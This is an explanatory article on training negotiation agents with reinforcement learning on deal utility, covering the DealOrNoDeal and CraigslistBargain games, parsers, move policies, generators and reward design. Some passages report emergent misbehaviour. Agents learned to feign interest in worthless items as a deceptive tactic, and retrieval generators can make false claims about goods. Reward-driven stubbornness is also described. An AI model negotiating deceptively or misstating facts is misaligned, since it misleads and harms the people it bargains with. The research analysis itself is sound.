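# Training negotiation agents to choose bargaining moves by reinforcement learning on deal utility

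## The bargaining games these agents play

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains in ordinary written language, with a person or another program, over a price or who gets which goods. It must choose a move, such as naming a price, insisting on it or accepting, and put that move into words. One line of research uses a separate component for each job and trains the one that chooses moves by reinforcement learning. The program plays many practice negotiations and shifts towards the moves that led to higher scores. The score, called the deal utility, is given at the end of each negotiation, and the designers compute it from the final deal as seen from one party's side.

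Most of this work has used two games: DealOrNoDeal, which researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published in 2017, and CraigslistBargain, which a Stanford group published a year later.

### One utterance and its act

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) represents utterances as coarse dialogue acts. A coarse dialogue act records what an utterance does in the negotiation, with a number where there is one, and leaves out most of the meaning. In one example, a seller lists a used television at $275. The buyer asks about scratches, remarks that the price is a little high for a ten-year-old television, and ends with "How about 150?" For the purposes of the bargaining, most of that reduces to propose(price=150). The seller replies with $245 and free delivery if the buyer lives close enough. The act for that reply is counter(245), which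 omits the delivery offer.

Separating strategy from text means choosing the act first and the sentence afterwards. Once the seller's side has settled on a price of 245, a different component can write the justification. In the Stanford design, a parser turns incoming sentences into acts, a move policy picks the next act, and a generator writes the sentence.

The year before, in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) took the opposite approach. They trained a single neural network to handle strategy and wording together, producing its replies word by word. This made data collection cheaper because nobody had to label the dialogues. He and colleagues objected that designers can hardly interpret or control the strategy of such networks, and that reinforcement learning often ruins their language.

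### Policy, reward and partner model

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action open to the agent in a given situation, which here means the conversation so far and whatever the agent knows privately. The available actions depend on the design. In act-level training the actions are coarse dialogue acts, and He and colleagues needed fewer than ten kinds, with prices rounded into bins. In word-level training each word is an action, and the human dialogues in CraigslistBargain contain nearly 14,000 different words.

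In these games, the agent receives its reward, a number, only when the talks end. If it made six moves and got 8 points, the reward does not show which moves helped. The usual learning rule, policy gradient, makes all the actions in a dialogue more likely when the reward was above the average so far, and less likely when it was below. A poor move can therefore become more likely because the dialogue happened to go well. Over thousands of dialogues such errors tend to cancel out, and moves that usually lead to good deals become more frequent.

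The agent needs a partner for those thousands of dialogues. A person could fill this role, but both groups used a partner model, a simulated negotiator trained only by supervised learning to imitate human negotiation dialogues. The agent therefore learns what works on an imitation of people, and only a test with people can show whether the same moves work on them.

Finally, each side has private information. It knows what the goods are worth to itself and has to infer from the talk what they are worth to the other. Facebook's account for lay readers, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, gives the obvious inference that someone who asks for the ball presumably values it. But people know that others draw this inference. DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015) point out in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* that parties often hide or misstate their interests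 to avoid exploitation, and so often miss deals that would have suited both sides.

### DealOrNoDeal

The first game derives from an exercise that DeVault and colleagues used, in which two people divide the paintings, lamps and records in a storage locker. It is a form of multi-issue bargaining, where the sides settle several issues at once and each has a private payoff. Lewis and colleagues replaced the antiques with books, hats and balls and had the players negotiate through typed messages.

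Two players see the same pool of 5 to 7 items. Each sees a private value for each type of item, drawn at random under three constraints: the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both. The players then exchange messages freely. When one signals that they have a deal, both separately enter the split they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both get zero. After ten turns, the players may also give up, and both get zero.

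Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for the maximum score, and admitted only workers in the United States with a long record of approved tasks. The dialogues average 6.6 turns, with fewer than eight words a turn. Any comparison with the human scores is therefore a comparison with people bargaining quickly for very little money.

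### A division worked through

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which describes a public copy of the data, includes one of these dialogues with both players' private values. The pool holds three books, one hat and two balls. The first player values each book at 0, the hat at 8 and each ball at 1. The second values each book at 1, the hat at 3 and each ball at 2. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, as the rules require.

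There are 24 ways to divide these six items. The first player has no use for books, so any division that gives them one wastes a point that the second player could have had. That leaves six divisions to consider:

| First player gets | Second player gets | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat, two balls | three books | 10 | 3 |
| hat, one ball | three books, one ball | 9 | 5 |
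| hat | three books, two balls | 8 | 7 |
| two balls | three books, hat | 2 | 6 |
| one ball | three books, hat, one ball | 1 | 8 |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the two players are about to settle on the fourth row, where the first has the balls and the second has the hat. If they trade the hat for the balls, they reach the third row, where the first player gains 6 points and the second gains 1. From there their interests conflict, because no further trade helps both. For each ball that moves to the first player, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 2.

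A deal is Pareto optimal if neither side's score can rise without the other's falling. All six rows except the fourth meet this definition, including the last, in which one player gets everything. Pareto optimality measures waste, not fairness, so an agent that takes all it can may still do well on it.

The two people in the recorded dialogue agreed on the deal in the third row, which gave them 8 and 7 points. Across the whole dataset, players reached agreement in 80.1% of dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average. Of the agreed deals, 76.9% were Pareto optimal; in the rest, one player could have scored more without the other scoring less. In a later study by He and colleagues, new workers played the same game under the conditions the researchers used to test their programs. These pairs agreed 78% of the time, and the two sides averaged 5.5 and 5.3 points.

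Hidden values are only part of the reason negotiators miss efficient deals. According to Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, people often miss them even when all the payoffs are public. Inexpert negotiators tend to assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and so never look for trades that would benefit both.

### CraigslistBargain

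He et al. found DealOrNoDeal convenient but limited, because most of what people type in such games is a bare offer. They built their own game from 1,402 advertisements on the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, in six categories: housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Mechanical Turk workers then played buyer and seller.

Both players see the description, any photos and the listing price. The buyer also sees a private target price, which the designers set at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price, so each advertisement yields three scenarios. The players chat in alternating turns. Either may enter a formal offer at any time, which the other accepts or rejects. Either may also quit, which ends the game without a deal. The designers encouraged workers to embellish the goods and to haggle over extras such as delivery. One buyer cited a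 sick mother, and another asked for a couple of films to be included with the DVD player. The 6,682 dialogues have about twice as many words per turn as those in DealOrNoDeal and five times the vocabulary.

The target price is the price a player aims for, not a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. The buyer of the television had a target of $192 and settled happily at $225. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* shows a sample record for a phone charger with a target of $7 for the buyer and $10 for the seller, and "None" in the field for each side's bottom line. The instructions don't set a price at which a player should walk away. The seller's target is the public listing price, so only the buyer's target is secret.

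In one of the more recent set-ups, the price game from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the buyer has a private budget and the seller has a private cost. For some products the budget is below the cost, so the right result is no deal.

The two standard games also differ in how far interests conflict. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes DealOrNoDeal as integrative, which means that a good trade can benefit both sides, and CraigslistBargain as distributive, where one side's gain is the other's loss. This is right for the price alone, because every dollar off is a dollar the seller does not get, so every price is Pareto optimal. Real haggling is less purely distributive because it can include other terms, such as the delivery included in the television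 sale, which may cost the seller little and save the buyer a lot. But He and colleagues computed utility from the final price only, so delivery did not count in training.

Human pairs reached a deal in 91% of the CraigslistBargain conversations that He and colleagues ran as a baseline, after about ten turns. On their utility scale, a party scores 1 for a deal at its own target and 0 for one at the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. The human average was −0.07, so people roughly split the difference on average, though many lopsided deals in both directions could produce the same figure.

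Neither dataset covers much of real-life bargaining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) credits Lewis and colleagues with foundational work, but finds that these and later bargaining datasets are not diverse or complex enough for robust evaluation. The objection is fair, but it applies more to claims about bargaining in general than to comparisons between two ways of training an agent on the same game.

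### Why negotiation, and what goes wrong

Lewis and colleagues chose negotiation because it demands complex language and reasoning, yet "success is easy to measure". Open-ended chat has no such measure, because a remark can have countless reasonable replies and someone has to judge which are good. In DealOrNoDeal, a program only has to look up the final split and add the points. Nine years later, Liu and colleagues chose price bargaining for the same reason. A program can compute the reward from the final price and each side's limit, without human ratings or a second language model as judge.

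If the reward depends only on the deal, training reinforces any way of talking that produces better deals, whether or not a person would put up with it. Researchers have run into three problems with this kind of reward.

One game is refusing to concede. He and colleagues report that their act-level agents trained on their own utility learned to name a price and stick to it. Their partner model often gave in after a few rounds, but people got annoyed, and many left without a deal. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported something similar early in the training of their buyer, which cut its opening offers so far that the talks went through a phase of deadlock.

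Agents rewarded only for the outcome can also develop degenerate language, which is repetitive, ungrammatical or unlike human speech. He et al. saw this in their word-level agents, several of which ended up repeating a few sentences whatever the other side wrote.

The third is deception. The best-known case is feigned interest, in which an agent asks for something it doesn't value so that giving it up later looks like a concession. Lewis and colleagues reported this behavior in 2017, and nobody had designed it into the agent. The agent in their published example had learned to negotiate word by word, rather than being trained on separate bargaining moves. It planned its replies with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the dialogue used to estimate what a candidate utterance will earn.

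In 2015, Gratch and colleagues had already described the trick of claiming to value an unwanted item and then trading that "invented" value for something else. DealOrNoDeal makes this possible because an item can be worth nothing to one player, as the books were to the first player in the worked example. That player, a human, opened by saying they loved basketball and reading. This may have been a bluff or only small talk, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest.

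## Turning a conversation into bargaining moves and back into text

### Bargaining acts before 2018

Researchers were training programs to choose bargaining acts by reinforcement learning long before the Stanford design, but they mostly left language out. In *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants* (English and Heeman, 2005), two programs had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each had private preferences, such as that a room with a red couch should also have a lamp. Both received the same score, so the task was cooperative. The policy chose among five acts: propose, accept, reject, inform (reveal a preference that the current proposal violates) and release the turn. It based the choice on five yes/no facts, such as whether a proposal was pending and whether the program had a better item to propose, which gives only 32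 possible situations. The policy could not distinguish a proposed blue chair from a proposed red desk, and a fixed procedure outside it picked the furniture.

This shortcut fails when the dispute is about amounts. In *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014) had two programs divide apples and oranges, and each could only accept an offer or propose a specific split. One program earned 300 points per apple and 200 per orange, and the other earned the reverse. There are nine possible offers with two of each fruit and 25 with four of each. Neither study produced any sentences. English and Heeman tested their policies only against other programs because they had not modeled parsing or generation.

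Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved to Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect and trade five kinds of resources and spend them on roads and settlements. Their program had 70 codes for trade offers, such as S4C for giving sheep in exchange for clay, and three replies to offers (accept, reject and counteroffer). The trained program won 53% of games against three of the game's rule-based bots, while a program that imitated human trades won 27%. A player only as strong as the bots would win 25%.

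*Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017) then tested such a program against people, who traded with it through a chat window. People won two of 11 games against three copies of it, and four of nine against programs that played the board in the same way but had learned to trade by imitation. That is too few games to rank the two programs. He et al. describe this system's replies as canned, meaning stock sentences.

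A stock sentence is enough in Catan because a code such as S4C contains the whole trade. But a buyer haggling over a used television may ask about scratches or offer to collect the set, and no list of codes covers everything people bring up. He and colleagues accepted that their acts would be incomplete. The policy bargains over the part that fits into a code, mainly the price, and the generator uses the full text of the conversation to help with the rest. The division into parser, policy and generator was already standard in dialogue systems for practical tasks. The deliberately incomplete act was new, and it also saved labor because a simple set of rules could label thousands of human dialogues without annotators.

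### The parser

An act consists of an intent, which names the kind of move, and sometimes an argument such as a price. The parser finds both with keyword patterns and a few if-then rules. He and colleagues used these intents for CraigslistBargain:

| Intent | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| intro | a greeting, "how are you" or "interested" |
| inquire | an opening such as "what", "when", "do" or "are" |
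| inform | the previous act was inquire |
| propose | the first price in the conversation |
| counter | a new price |
| insist | the same offer as the previous one |
| vague-price | no price, but a phrase such as "come down", "lowest" or "too high" |
| agree | "ok", "great", "deal" and similar words, without a sign of disagreement |
| disagree | "no", "not", "n't", "nothing" |

If several patterns match, the parser picks the matching intent that comes first in its list. If none match, it outputs "unknown". The order matters in the television dialogue from the previous section, where the seller answers a question about the set's condition. The answer matches disagree because it contains "aren't" and inform because it follows a question, and its published label is inform.

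Prices need a separate test because many numbers in these conversations are not prices. A number with a dollar sign counts as a price. A number without one counts only if the words on either side of it also appear next to prices in the training data and it is no more than 1.5 times the listing price, which is $412.50 for the television. The buyer's message about the price has three numbers without dollar signs: the listing price of 275, the set's age of 10 years and the suggested 150. The word "year" should rule out the 10, but the other two both look like prices. A human reader can easily tell that the buyer mentions 275 only to complain about it, but He and colleagues do not explain how the parser settles on 150, the published label.

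In DealOrNoDeal, the argument is a division of the items. The parser looks for "I" or "you", an object and a count, and assigns each object to the person mentioned most recently.

Raw prices would be hard to learn from, since $150 is far too much for a phone charger and next to nothing for a car. The system therefore converts each price to a position on a scale where the agent's bottom line is 0 and its target is 1, and rounds it to two decimals. The buyer's bottom line is the listing price. The seller's target is the listing price and its bottom line is 70% of that, a fixed figure that doesn't depend on the buyer's secret target. For the television, this gives:

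- buyer's scale: (275 − price) / (275 − 192)
- seller's scale: (price − 192.50) / (275 − 192.50)

The buyer's first suggestion of $150 is 1.51 on the buyer's scale, well past the target, and −0.52 on the seller's. The seller's price of $245 is 0.36 on the buyer's scale and 0.64 on the seller's, and the final price of $225 is 0.60 and 0.39. A step of 0.01 on the buyer's scale equals 83 cents for this item and 3 cents for the $10 phone charger with a $7 target, so a pattern of concessions learned on cheap goods can carry over to expensive ones. These positions only encode prices for the policy, and the deal utility has a different zero point.

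### The move policy

The move policy is a neural network that takes the scenario c and the acts so far, and gives a probability p(z<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t−1</sub>, c) for each possible act z<sub>t</sub> at turn t. It never receives the words of the conversation. He and colleagues regard this as the main restriction in the design, and imposed it to reduce the risk that reinforcement learning would ruin the agent's language.

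The network produces an act's intent first and then its price, so the television seller's reply is "counter" followed by "0.64". It consists of two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. One processes the partner's acts, and the other produces the agent's own. They pass this summary back and forth throughout the conversation, so an early offer can still affect a late decision.

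He and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate people. In the television dialogue, the human seller answered the sequence greet, greet, inquire, inform, propose(150) with counter(245), so training makes that answer more likely after that sequence. Reinforcement learning later starts from the resulting supervised model. Because prices are rounded, the model has only 101 price positions from bottom line to target, plus those beyond either end, to combine with a handful of intents.

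### The generator

The generator retrieves sentences that people wrote in the training dialogues. He et al. stored each human message together with the message it answered and the acts of both. In the stored text, they replaced the prices that appeared in the acts with a placeholder, so "How about $150?" became "How about [price]?"

Suppose the program is selling the television and the policy has chosen counter(245) in reply to propose(150). The generator keeps only the stored replies in which a counter answered a propose, and ranks them by how closely the message each one answered resembles the buyer's latest message. It measures this resemblance with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, so an exchange in which another buyer complained about an old TV should rank high. The generator then picks one of the top few replies at random, favoring sentences that a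 simple statistical model of word order rates as likely, and fills in the blank with 245.

### The television sale, turn by turn

With the program as the seller, and assuming that it picks the same acts as the human seller did, the whole sale runs like this:

| Buyer's message | Parser's output | Policy's choice | What the generator retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks whether the TV is still available | greet | greet | a greeting that answered a similar greeting |
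| asks about condition, scratches and repairs | inquire | inform | an answer to a similar question |
| calls 275 a little high and suggests 150 | propose(150) | counter(245) | a counter-offer to a first offer, with 245 in the blank |
| mentions the age again and asks for 225 with delivery | counter(225) | agree | an acceptance of a counter-offer |
| "Great thanks!" | agree | offer(225) | nothing, because this is a formal offer |
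| accepts the formal offer | accept | none | nothing |

The published dialogue labels both openings as greet, a label that the CraigslistBargain rules merge into intro. The parser labels "Great thanks!" as agree because it contains the word "great", but this does no harm here.

The question about scratches is harder for the system than the haggling. The policy chooses only to inform, an act that doesn't include the answer. The generator then searches for a human reply to a similar question, and no step checks that reply against the advertisement. If the closest match came from someone whose set was scratched, the program would say this one is scratched too. It can just as easily make a false claim in the seller's favor.

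Retrieval can also add terms to a deal. If the generator reuses the original television seller's counter-offer in another sale, the program promises free delivery even though the policy chose only a price.

### Setting prices by rule

Because people can read the acts, designers can replace part of the learned policy with hand-written rules. He et al. built such a hybrid policy. A simple statistical model, trained on the human dialogues, predicts the next intent from the previous ones, and rules set the price. When the model predicts a counter-offer, the agent splits the difference between the two sides' current proposals. It rejects a formal offer that is worse than its bottom line and accepts any other.

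If the listing price counts as the seller's opening proposal, a hybrid seller would answer the television buyer's $150 with $212.50, a much larger concession than the human seller's $245. Later, when the latest offers were $245 and $225, it would ask for $235, whereas the human seller agreed to $225.

The rules as He and colleagues state them have gaps that a partner could exploit. A buyer who opened at $50 would get a counter-offer of $162.50, even though the seller rejects formal offers below $192.50. The gap is larger in the buyer's role. If the rule uses the same bottom lines as the price scale, a hybrid buyer accepts any formal offer up to the full listing price of $275, so a seller only has to enter that amount. But anyone who reads the rules can find and close these gaps, whereas a similar weakness in a learned pricing policy may only show up in testing.

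The DealOrNoDeal rules are more careful because the agent estimates what each item is worth to the partner. When the agent and partner disagree, the agent gives up the item for which its own value minus the partner's estimated value is lowest, and takes one that it believes is worth nothing to the partner. In the previous section's division of books, hat and balls, the second player valued the hat at 3 and the first valued it at 8. With correct estimates, a hybrid agent in the second player's place would give up the hat first and ask for the books, which were worth nothing to the first player. Both moves fit the efficient deal that the two people reached.

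Xiao and Georgila, in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue*, divided the work similarly in a furniture task like English and Heeman's. Reinforcement learning chose a bare act, such as propose, and hand-written rules added the item and its value. The hybrid policy in CraigslistBargain does not use reinforcement learning, because its model of intents only imitates the order in which people make their moves.

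### Retrieved or newly written sentences

The generator could also be a neural network that writes new sentences. He and colleagues published two conversations about a fitness tracker listed at $60 that illustrate the trade-off. In each, the buyer was a program trained only to imitate people. One program generated its replies word by word and told the seller "i 'm not sure i 'm not sure i 'm interested." It later agreed to pay the full $60, with delivery.

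The other program chose acts and retrieved its sentences. Its English was fine, but when the seller mentioned a black band and a white band, it asked whether they had "bought an extra one by mistake", and the seller had to explain that the tracker comes with two. The program then offered $36, and after the seller came down to $50 it got the tracker for $49. A single pair of conversations cannot show which method bargains better, but each program's flaws are typical of its method. A network that writes its own sentences can fit them to the item being sold, but it can also produce broken text. A retrieved sentence is as grammatical as its human author made it, but it was written for a different conversation and may not fit the current one.

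Retrieval also keeps the program's sentences human-written during reinforcement learning, because training changes the probabilities of the acts and not the stored sentences. The program may still become repetitive if it keeps choosing the same act. In newer systems, a large language model often writes the sentence for the chosen move, which removes the need for stored replies.

### What the acts leave out

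He and colleagues call what remains of a message once the price is settled "open-ended justification", but in their own examples it also includes terms of the deal. The policy treats $225 with delivery and $225 without it as the same act, although delivery requires the seller to drive across town. Another buyer offered $20 and told the seller to keep the helmet. The act records the $20 but not the change in what is for sale. Because of that change, the offer can no longer be compared with earlier ones.

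The rules also drop conditions, sometimes with worse results. The buyer who wanted films included with the DVD player ended the request with "you have yourself a deal." Because the message contains the word "deal" and no price, the rules label it "agree" unless it follows a question. A formal offer usually comes next, but the policy's input doesn't show that the buyer expects films with the player.

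The rules also handle reasons poorly. The buyer with the sick mother wrote that they "can't pay very much". The rules treat "can't" as a sign of disagreement, so an appeal from someone who wants the item gets the same label as a flat refusal. A refusal can also contain no refusing word. In the Catan chats that Keizer and colleagues used, a player who was offered wheat replied "i have a bounty crop", meaning that they already had plenty. Human annotators marked this as a refusal, but it matches none of the keywords in He and colleagues' table.

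Factual claims are often lost because each message gets only one intent. In the sample record on the dataset's Hugging Face card, a buyer asks whether a phone charger will work in their car and also names a price of $5. The label records only the price. The seller's answer begins "It will work", and the rules label it unknown because the buyer's message was not labeled as a question.

None of this lowered the agent's score in training, which depended only on the final price, but it does limit what the policy can learn. Because there is no act for offering delivery, the policy cannot learn to trade delivery for a higher price. Designers could add acts and arguments for such terms, as the annotators of the Catan chats did by recording which resource each player would give or receive. But each addition requires more rules and leaves fewer examples of each act to learn from. Another approach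 lets a network learn its own codes for sentences and uses these as moves. He et al. object that such codes can be interpreted only after training and give designers no control over the strategy.

### When the parser is wrong

The acts are incomplete by design, but the parser also makes mistakes. For their 2025 paper, *Negotiation Dialogue System Using a Deep Learning-Based Parser*, Morimoto, Fujita and Watanabe ran the rules on 38,688 utterances from CraigslistBargain. The most common label was "unknown", at almost 25%. They also had seven people label 5,987 of the dialogues, with a second person checking each utterance. The rules matched the human labels only 44% of the time, while parsers built on Google's 2018 language model BERT and three of its variants matched them about 83% of the time.

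The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules. Morimoto and colleagues had added two intents that the old parser could never output, one for thanks and one for extra information that nobody had asked for. But these two account for only 7% of the utterances in their test, far less than the gap of 39 percentage points. They also changed some definitions, so that insist, for example, now includes defending a price as well as repeating it. Most of the unknown utterances do seem to have had a recognizable purpose, because human annotators found only about 1% that fitted no intent.

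Even the new parsers had difficulty recognizing the "insist" intent. The best scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases a parser finds with how many of its findings are right, while scores for most of the common intents were above 0.8. This gap is serious for bargaining because a program can't adjust to the other side standing firm if it can't recognize when that is happening. Morimoto and colleagues still report better utility and fairness when people negotiated with a system that used the new kind of parser.

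One parsing error affects several parts of the system. If the parser labels the request for films as an agreement, the policy chooses its next move as though the sale were settled. The generator then searches only stored replies to agreements, so its wording also assumes a agreement. The false agreement stays in the sequence of acts, where it can influence every later choice. The buyer may object in the next message, but the policy receives the objection only as another act, with nothing to connect it to the films.

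The parser also introduces errors before the program negotiates with anyone, because it labels the human dialogues that the policy imitates and the replies that the generator stores. A policy that copies people's acts will sometimes choose "unknown", and the generator then looks for a reply among the sentences that the parser's rules failed to classify. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of the system's responses may not reflect the intended act. They extrapolated that figure from the human utterances and did not measure it on the program's own replies.

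There is some evidence that a policy can cope with misread acts. In their furniture task, Xiao and Georgila randomly replaced an act or its content with a wrong one 30% of the time. A trained program and a simulated partner still found the best arrangement in 86% of dialogues, and results followed a similar pattern with less noise. However, their programs had acts for confirming and correcting, so when one misread "white table" as "blue table", it asked for confirmation and the other corrected it. The list of acts used by He and colleagues has none for checking what the other side meant. A rule-based parser will also misread the same phrase in the same way each time a person repeats it, whereas the errors in the furniture task were random.

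## Setting the deal utility as the reward

### Scoring a price

To score a finished deal, He and colleagues did not use the price scale that feeds the move policy, but the utility scale on which a party gets 1 at its own target and 0 at the midpoint. If L is the listing price (the seller's target), T is the buyer's target and M is their midpoint, (L + T) / 2, a sale at price P has these utilities:

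- buyer: (M − P) / (M − T)
- seller: (P − M) / (L − M)

The two denominators are equal, so the two scores always add up to zero.

The television has a listing price of $275 and a target of $192, so the midpoint is $233.50, and each $41.50 away from it changes utility by one unit. The sale at $225 was $8.50 below the midpoint, which gives the buyer about +0.20 and the seller about −0.20. A sale at the buyer's first suggestion of $150 would have given the buyer +2.01, since the published formula has no upper limit.

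The seller's score depends on the buyer's target price, which the seller never sees. Suppose the television sells for $240. The seller scores +0.49 if the buyer's target was 50% of the listing price, +0.15 if it was 70%, and −1.55 if it was 90%. The last score is negative because that buyer was aiming to pay $247.50 and got the television for less. The score is a reasonable measure of how well the seller did against that buyer, but the seller can learn to score well only by picking up clues to the target from the buyer's offers.

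### Scoring a division of items

In DealOrNoDeal, the utility is the total private value of the items an agent receives. In the division worked through earlier, the first player scored 8 points for the hat and the second scored 7 for three books and two balls. A reward based on the agent's own points does not count what the partner gains. The first player would also have scored 8 by keeping the hat and all three books, but the second player's score would have fallen from 7 to 4. With this reward, a trained agent has a reason to give up books that are worth nothing to it only because the partner is then more likely to agree.

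### Rewards for fairness and length

He et al. also trained agents on two other rewards. The fairness reward is the negative of the gap between the two sides' utilities, so the best score is 0. The television sale scores about −0.41, and a sale at $233.50 would score 0. A seller trained on fairness again doesn't know the buyer's target, so it cannot work out the midpoint. He et al. report that this agent tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first.

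A reward based on the difference between scores can also fail to penalize waste. In the same division of books, hat and balls, the deal worth 8 and 7 points has a difference of 1. If the first player instead gets all the books and both balls, and the second gets only the hat, they score 2 and 3 points, which is also a difference of 1. The fairness reward is the same for both deals, although the first is better for both players. A reward that added the two scores would be 15 for the first deal and 5 for the second.

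The length reward is the number of utterances in the dialogue. It is useful for testing whether designers can change an agent's behavior by changing only the reward, although no seller would want an agent that talks for as long as possible. The act-level agent trained on this reward asked more questions and put off making formal offers.

### What a failed negotiation costs

All three rewards are −1 if the talks end without a deal. This penalty strongly affects how stubborn an agent becomes, as an illustrative calculation (not from He and colleagues) shows.

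Suppose the television buyer can either insist on $192 or compromise at about $225. Insisting is worth 1 if the seller gives in, which happens with probability p. Compromising is worth 0.2, and the seller accepts with probability 0.84, the agreement rate of He and colleagues' supervised act-level agent with people. If d is the no-deal reward, the average rewards are:

- insisting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × d
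- compromising: 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.16 × d

If the reward for no deal is −1, insisting has an average reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that it leads to a deal, and compromising has an average reward of 0.008. Insisting is therefore better when p is above about 0.50. If the reward for no deal is 0, the averages are p and 0.168, so insisting is better when p is above about 0.17. A buyer would then do better by insisting even if it failed to reach a deal four times out of five.

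The no-deal reward also creates a reservation price, at which the agent scores the same with or without a deal:

| No-deal reward | Insisting pays if p is above | Buyer's implied reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | $233.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.32 | $245.95 |
| −1 | 0.50 | $275.00 |

If a failed negotiation scores −1, the buyer should accept any price up to the listing price, and the seller should accept any price down to the buyer's target. If it scores 0, both limits move to the midpoint between those two prices, and a sale at any other price leaves one side worse off than no sale. Policy gradient makes this worse because it compares each reward with the average so far. If an agent has been averaging −0.1, a failed negotiation scored at 0 is better than average, so training makes the moves that led to it more likely.

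Under the fairness reward, a television sale more than $20.75 from the midpoint scores below −1, the score for no deal, so an agent trained on this reward should prefer no sale to a somewhat lopsided one. In DealOrNoDeal, if fairness is measured in points, as in He and colleagues' results, the good deal worth 8 and 7 points scores the same as no deal.

A real agent can also insist for a few rounds and then compromise, and p depends on the partner. This is why a no-deal reward of −1 did not stop He and colleagues' act-level utility agent from becoming stubborn against a partner model that often gave in. With people, the agent reached a deal in only 22% of its CraigslistBargain negotiations.

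The value assigned to no deal also affects how researchers interpret their results. In DealOrNoDeal, a failed negotiation is worth 0 points. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) compared agents trained on their own points with agents trained for fairness, and found no significant difference in the points they earned when negotiating with people. In negotiations where nobody walked away, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28. That higher average excludes the lost deals, which anyone deploying the selfish agents would also have to accept.

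Outside the laboratory, how much a negotiator loses when talks fail depends on the alternatives. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once and can send only a limited number of messages. If one buyer refuses, the seller can still sell to another, so a failed conversation mainly uses up messages. A game with a single partner has no such alternative, so the designers have to choose a number to represent its value.

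### Three reward designs from 2026

More recent studies train large language models on the same kind of reward, but they place the no-deal outcome differently.

Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer with its share of the bargaining range. If B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the final price, the reward for a deal is (B − P) / |B − C|, limited to values between −1 and 1. In one of their examples, the buyer has $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Paying $30 earns 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79, and paying the full $56 earns 0. Walking away or running out of turns also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required output format, the negotiation stops and the reward is −1.

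This no-deal reward of 0 is as severe as He and colleagues' −1 because the scales differ. In both designs, no deal earns the same reward as buying at the highest price the buyer should pay. If the television buyer had a budget of $275 and the seller a cost of $192, Liu and colleagues' formula would give 0.60 for the sale at $225, and insisting on $192 would again be worthwhile only if p was above about 0.50. The severity of a no-deal reward depends on where it ranks among the rewards for possible deals, so designers can't compare no-deal rewards by their size alone.

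Some of the products in this study cost the seller more than the buyer can spend. Liu and colleagues describe the reward for such a deal as a "directional penalty" between −1 and 0, but their formula gives a flat −1. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $60, the lowest possible price is $60, because the simulated seller cannot sell below cost. That price scores −10 / 10 = −1. Any higher price would score lower, but the limit brings it back to −1. The buyer still has a reason to walk away, which earns 0, but no reason to prefer overspending by $10 to overspending by $50.

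Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to agree on contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as the price, interior and service plan of a car. The reward for a deal is the seller's utility, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. A seller that fails to reach a deal receives −0.3. They also deduct up to 0.05 for turns that a program cannot parse and up to 0.05 for using more than nine of the twelve permitted rounds. A seller that reaches a contract worth 0.60 after ten rounds, with one unreadable turn out of ten, receives 0.60 − 0.005 − 0.017, or about 0.58.

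Tabacof and Joglekar deliberately scored no deal lower than the worst contract, so the seller has no outside option. On the television buyer's scale, their reward of −0.3 for no deal would be −1.6 if the listing price counts as the worst deal, and insisting would be worthwhile only if p was above about 0.58. This design pushes the agent towards agreement more strongly than the others discussed here. It suits a business that would rather sign any contract on offer than none, but not one whose worst contract would lose money. Tabacof and Joglekar fixed the penalty before training and never tuned it, so their results do not show whether −0.3 works better than some other value.

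Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models as both buyers and sellers, each with a reservation price. Their reward adds four parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

Parsing is the share of messages that contain a readable command, and execution is the share of those commands that run. The consistency part has two checks, each worth 0.25 in the total. An agent fails the first if it accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, and the second if it proposes terms worse for the other side than terms that side has already rejected. Utility is the agent's share of the gap between the two reservation prices, or 0 if there is no deal.

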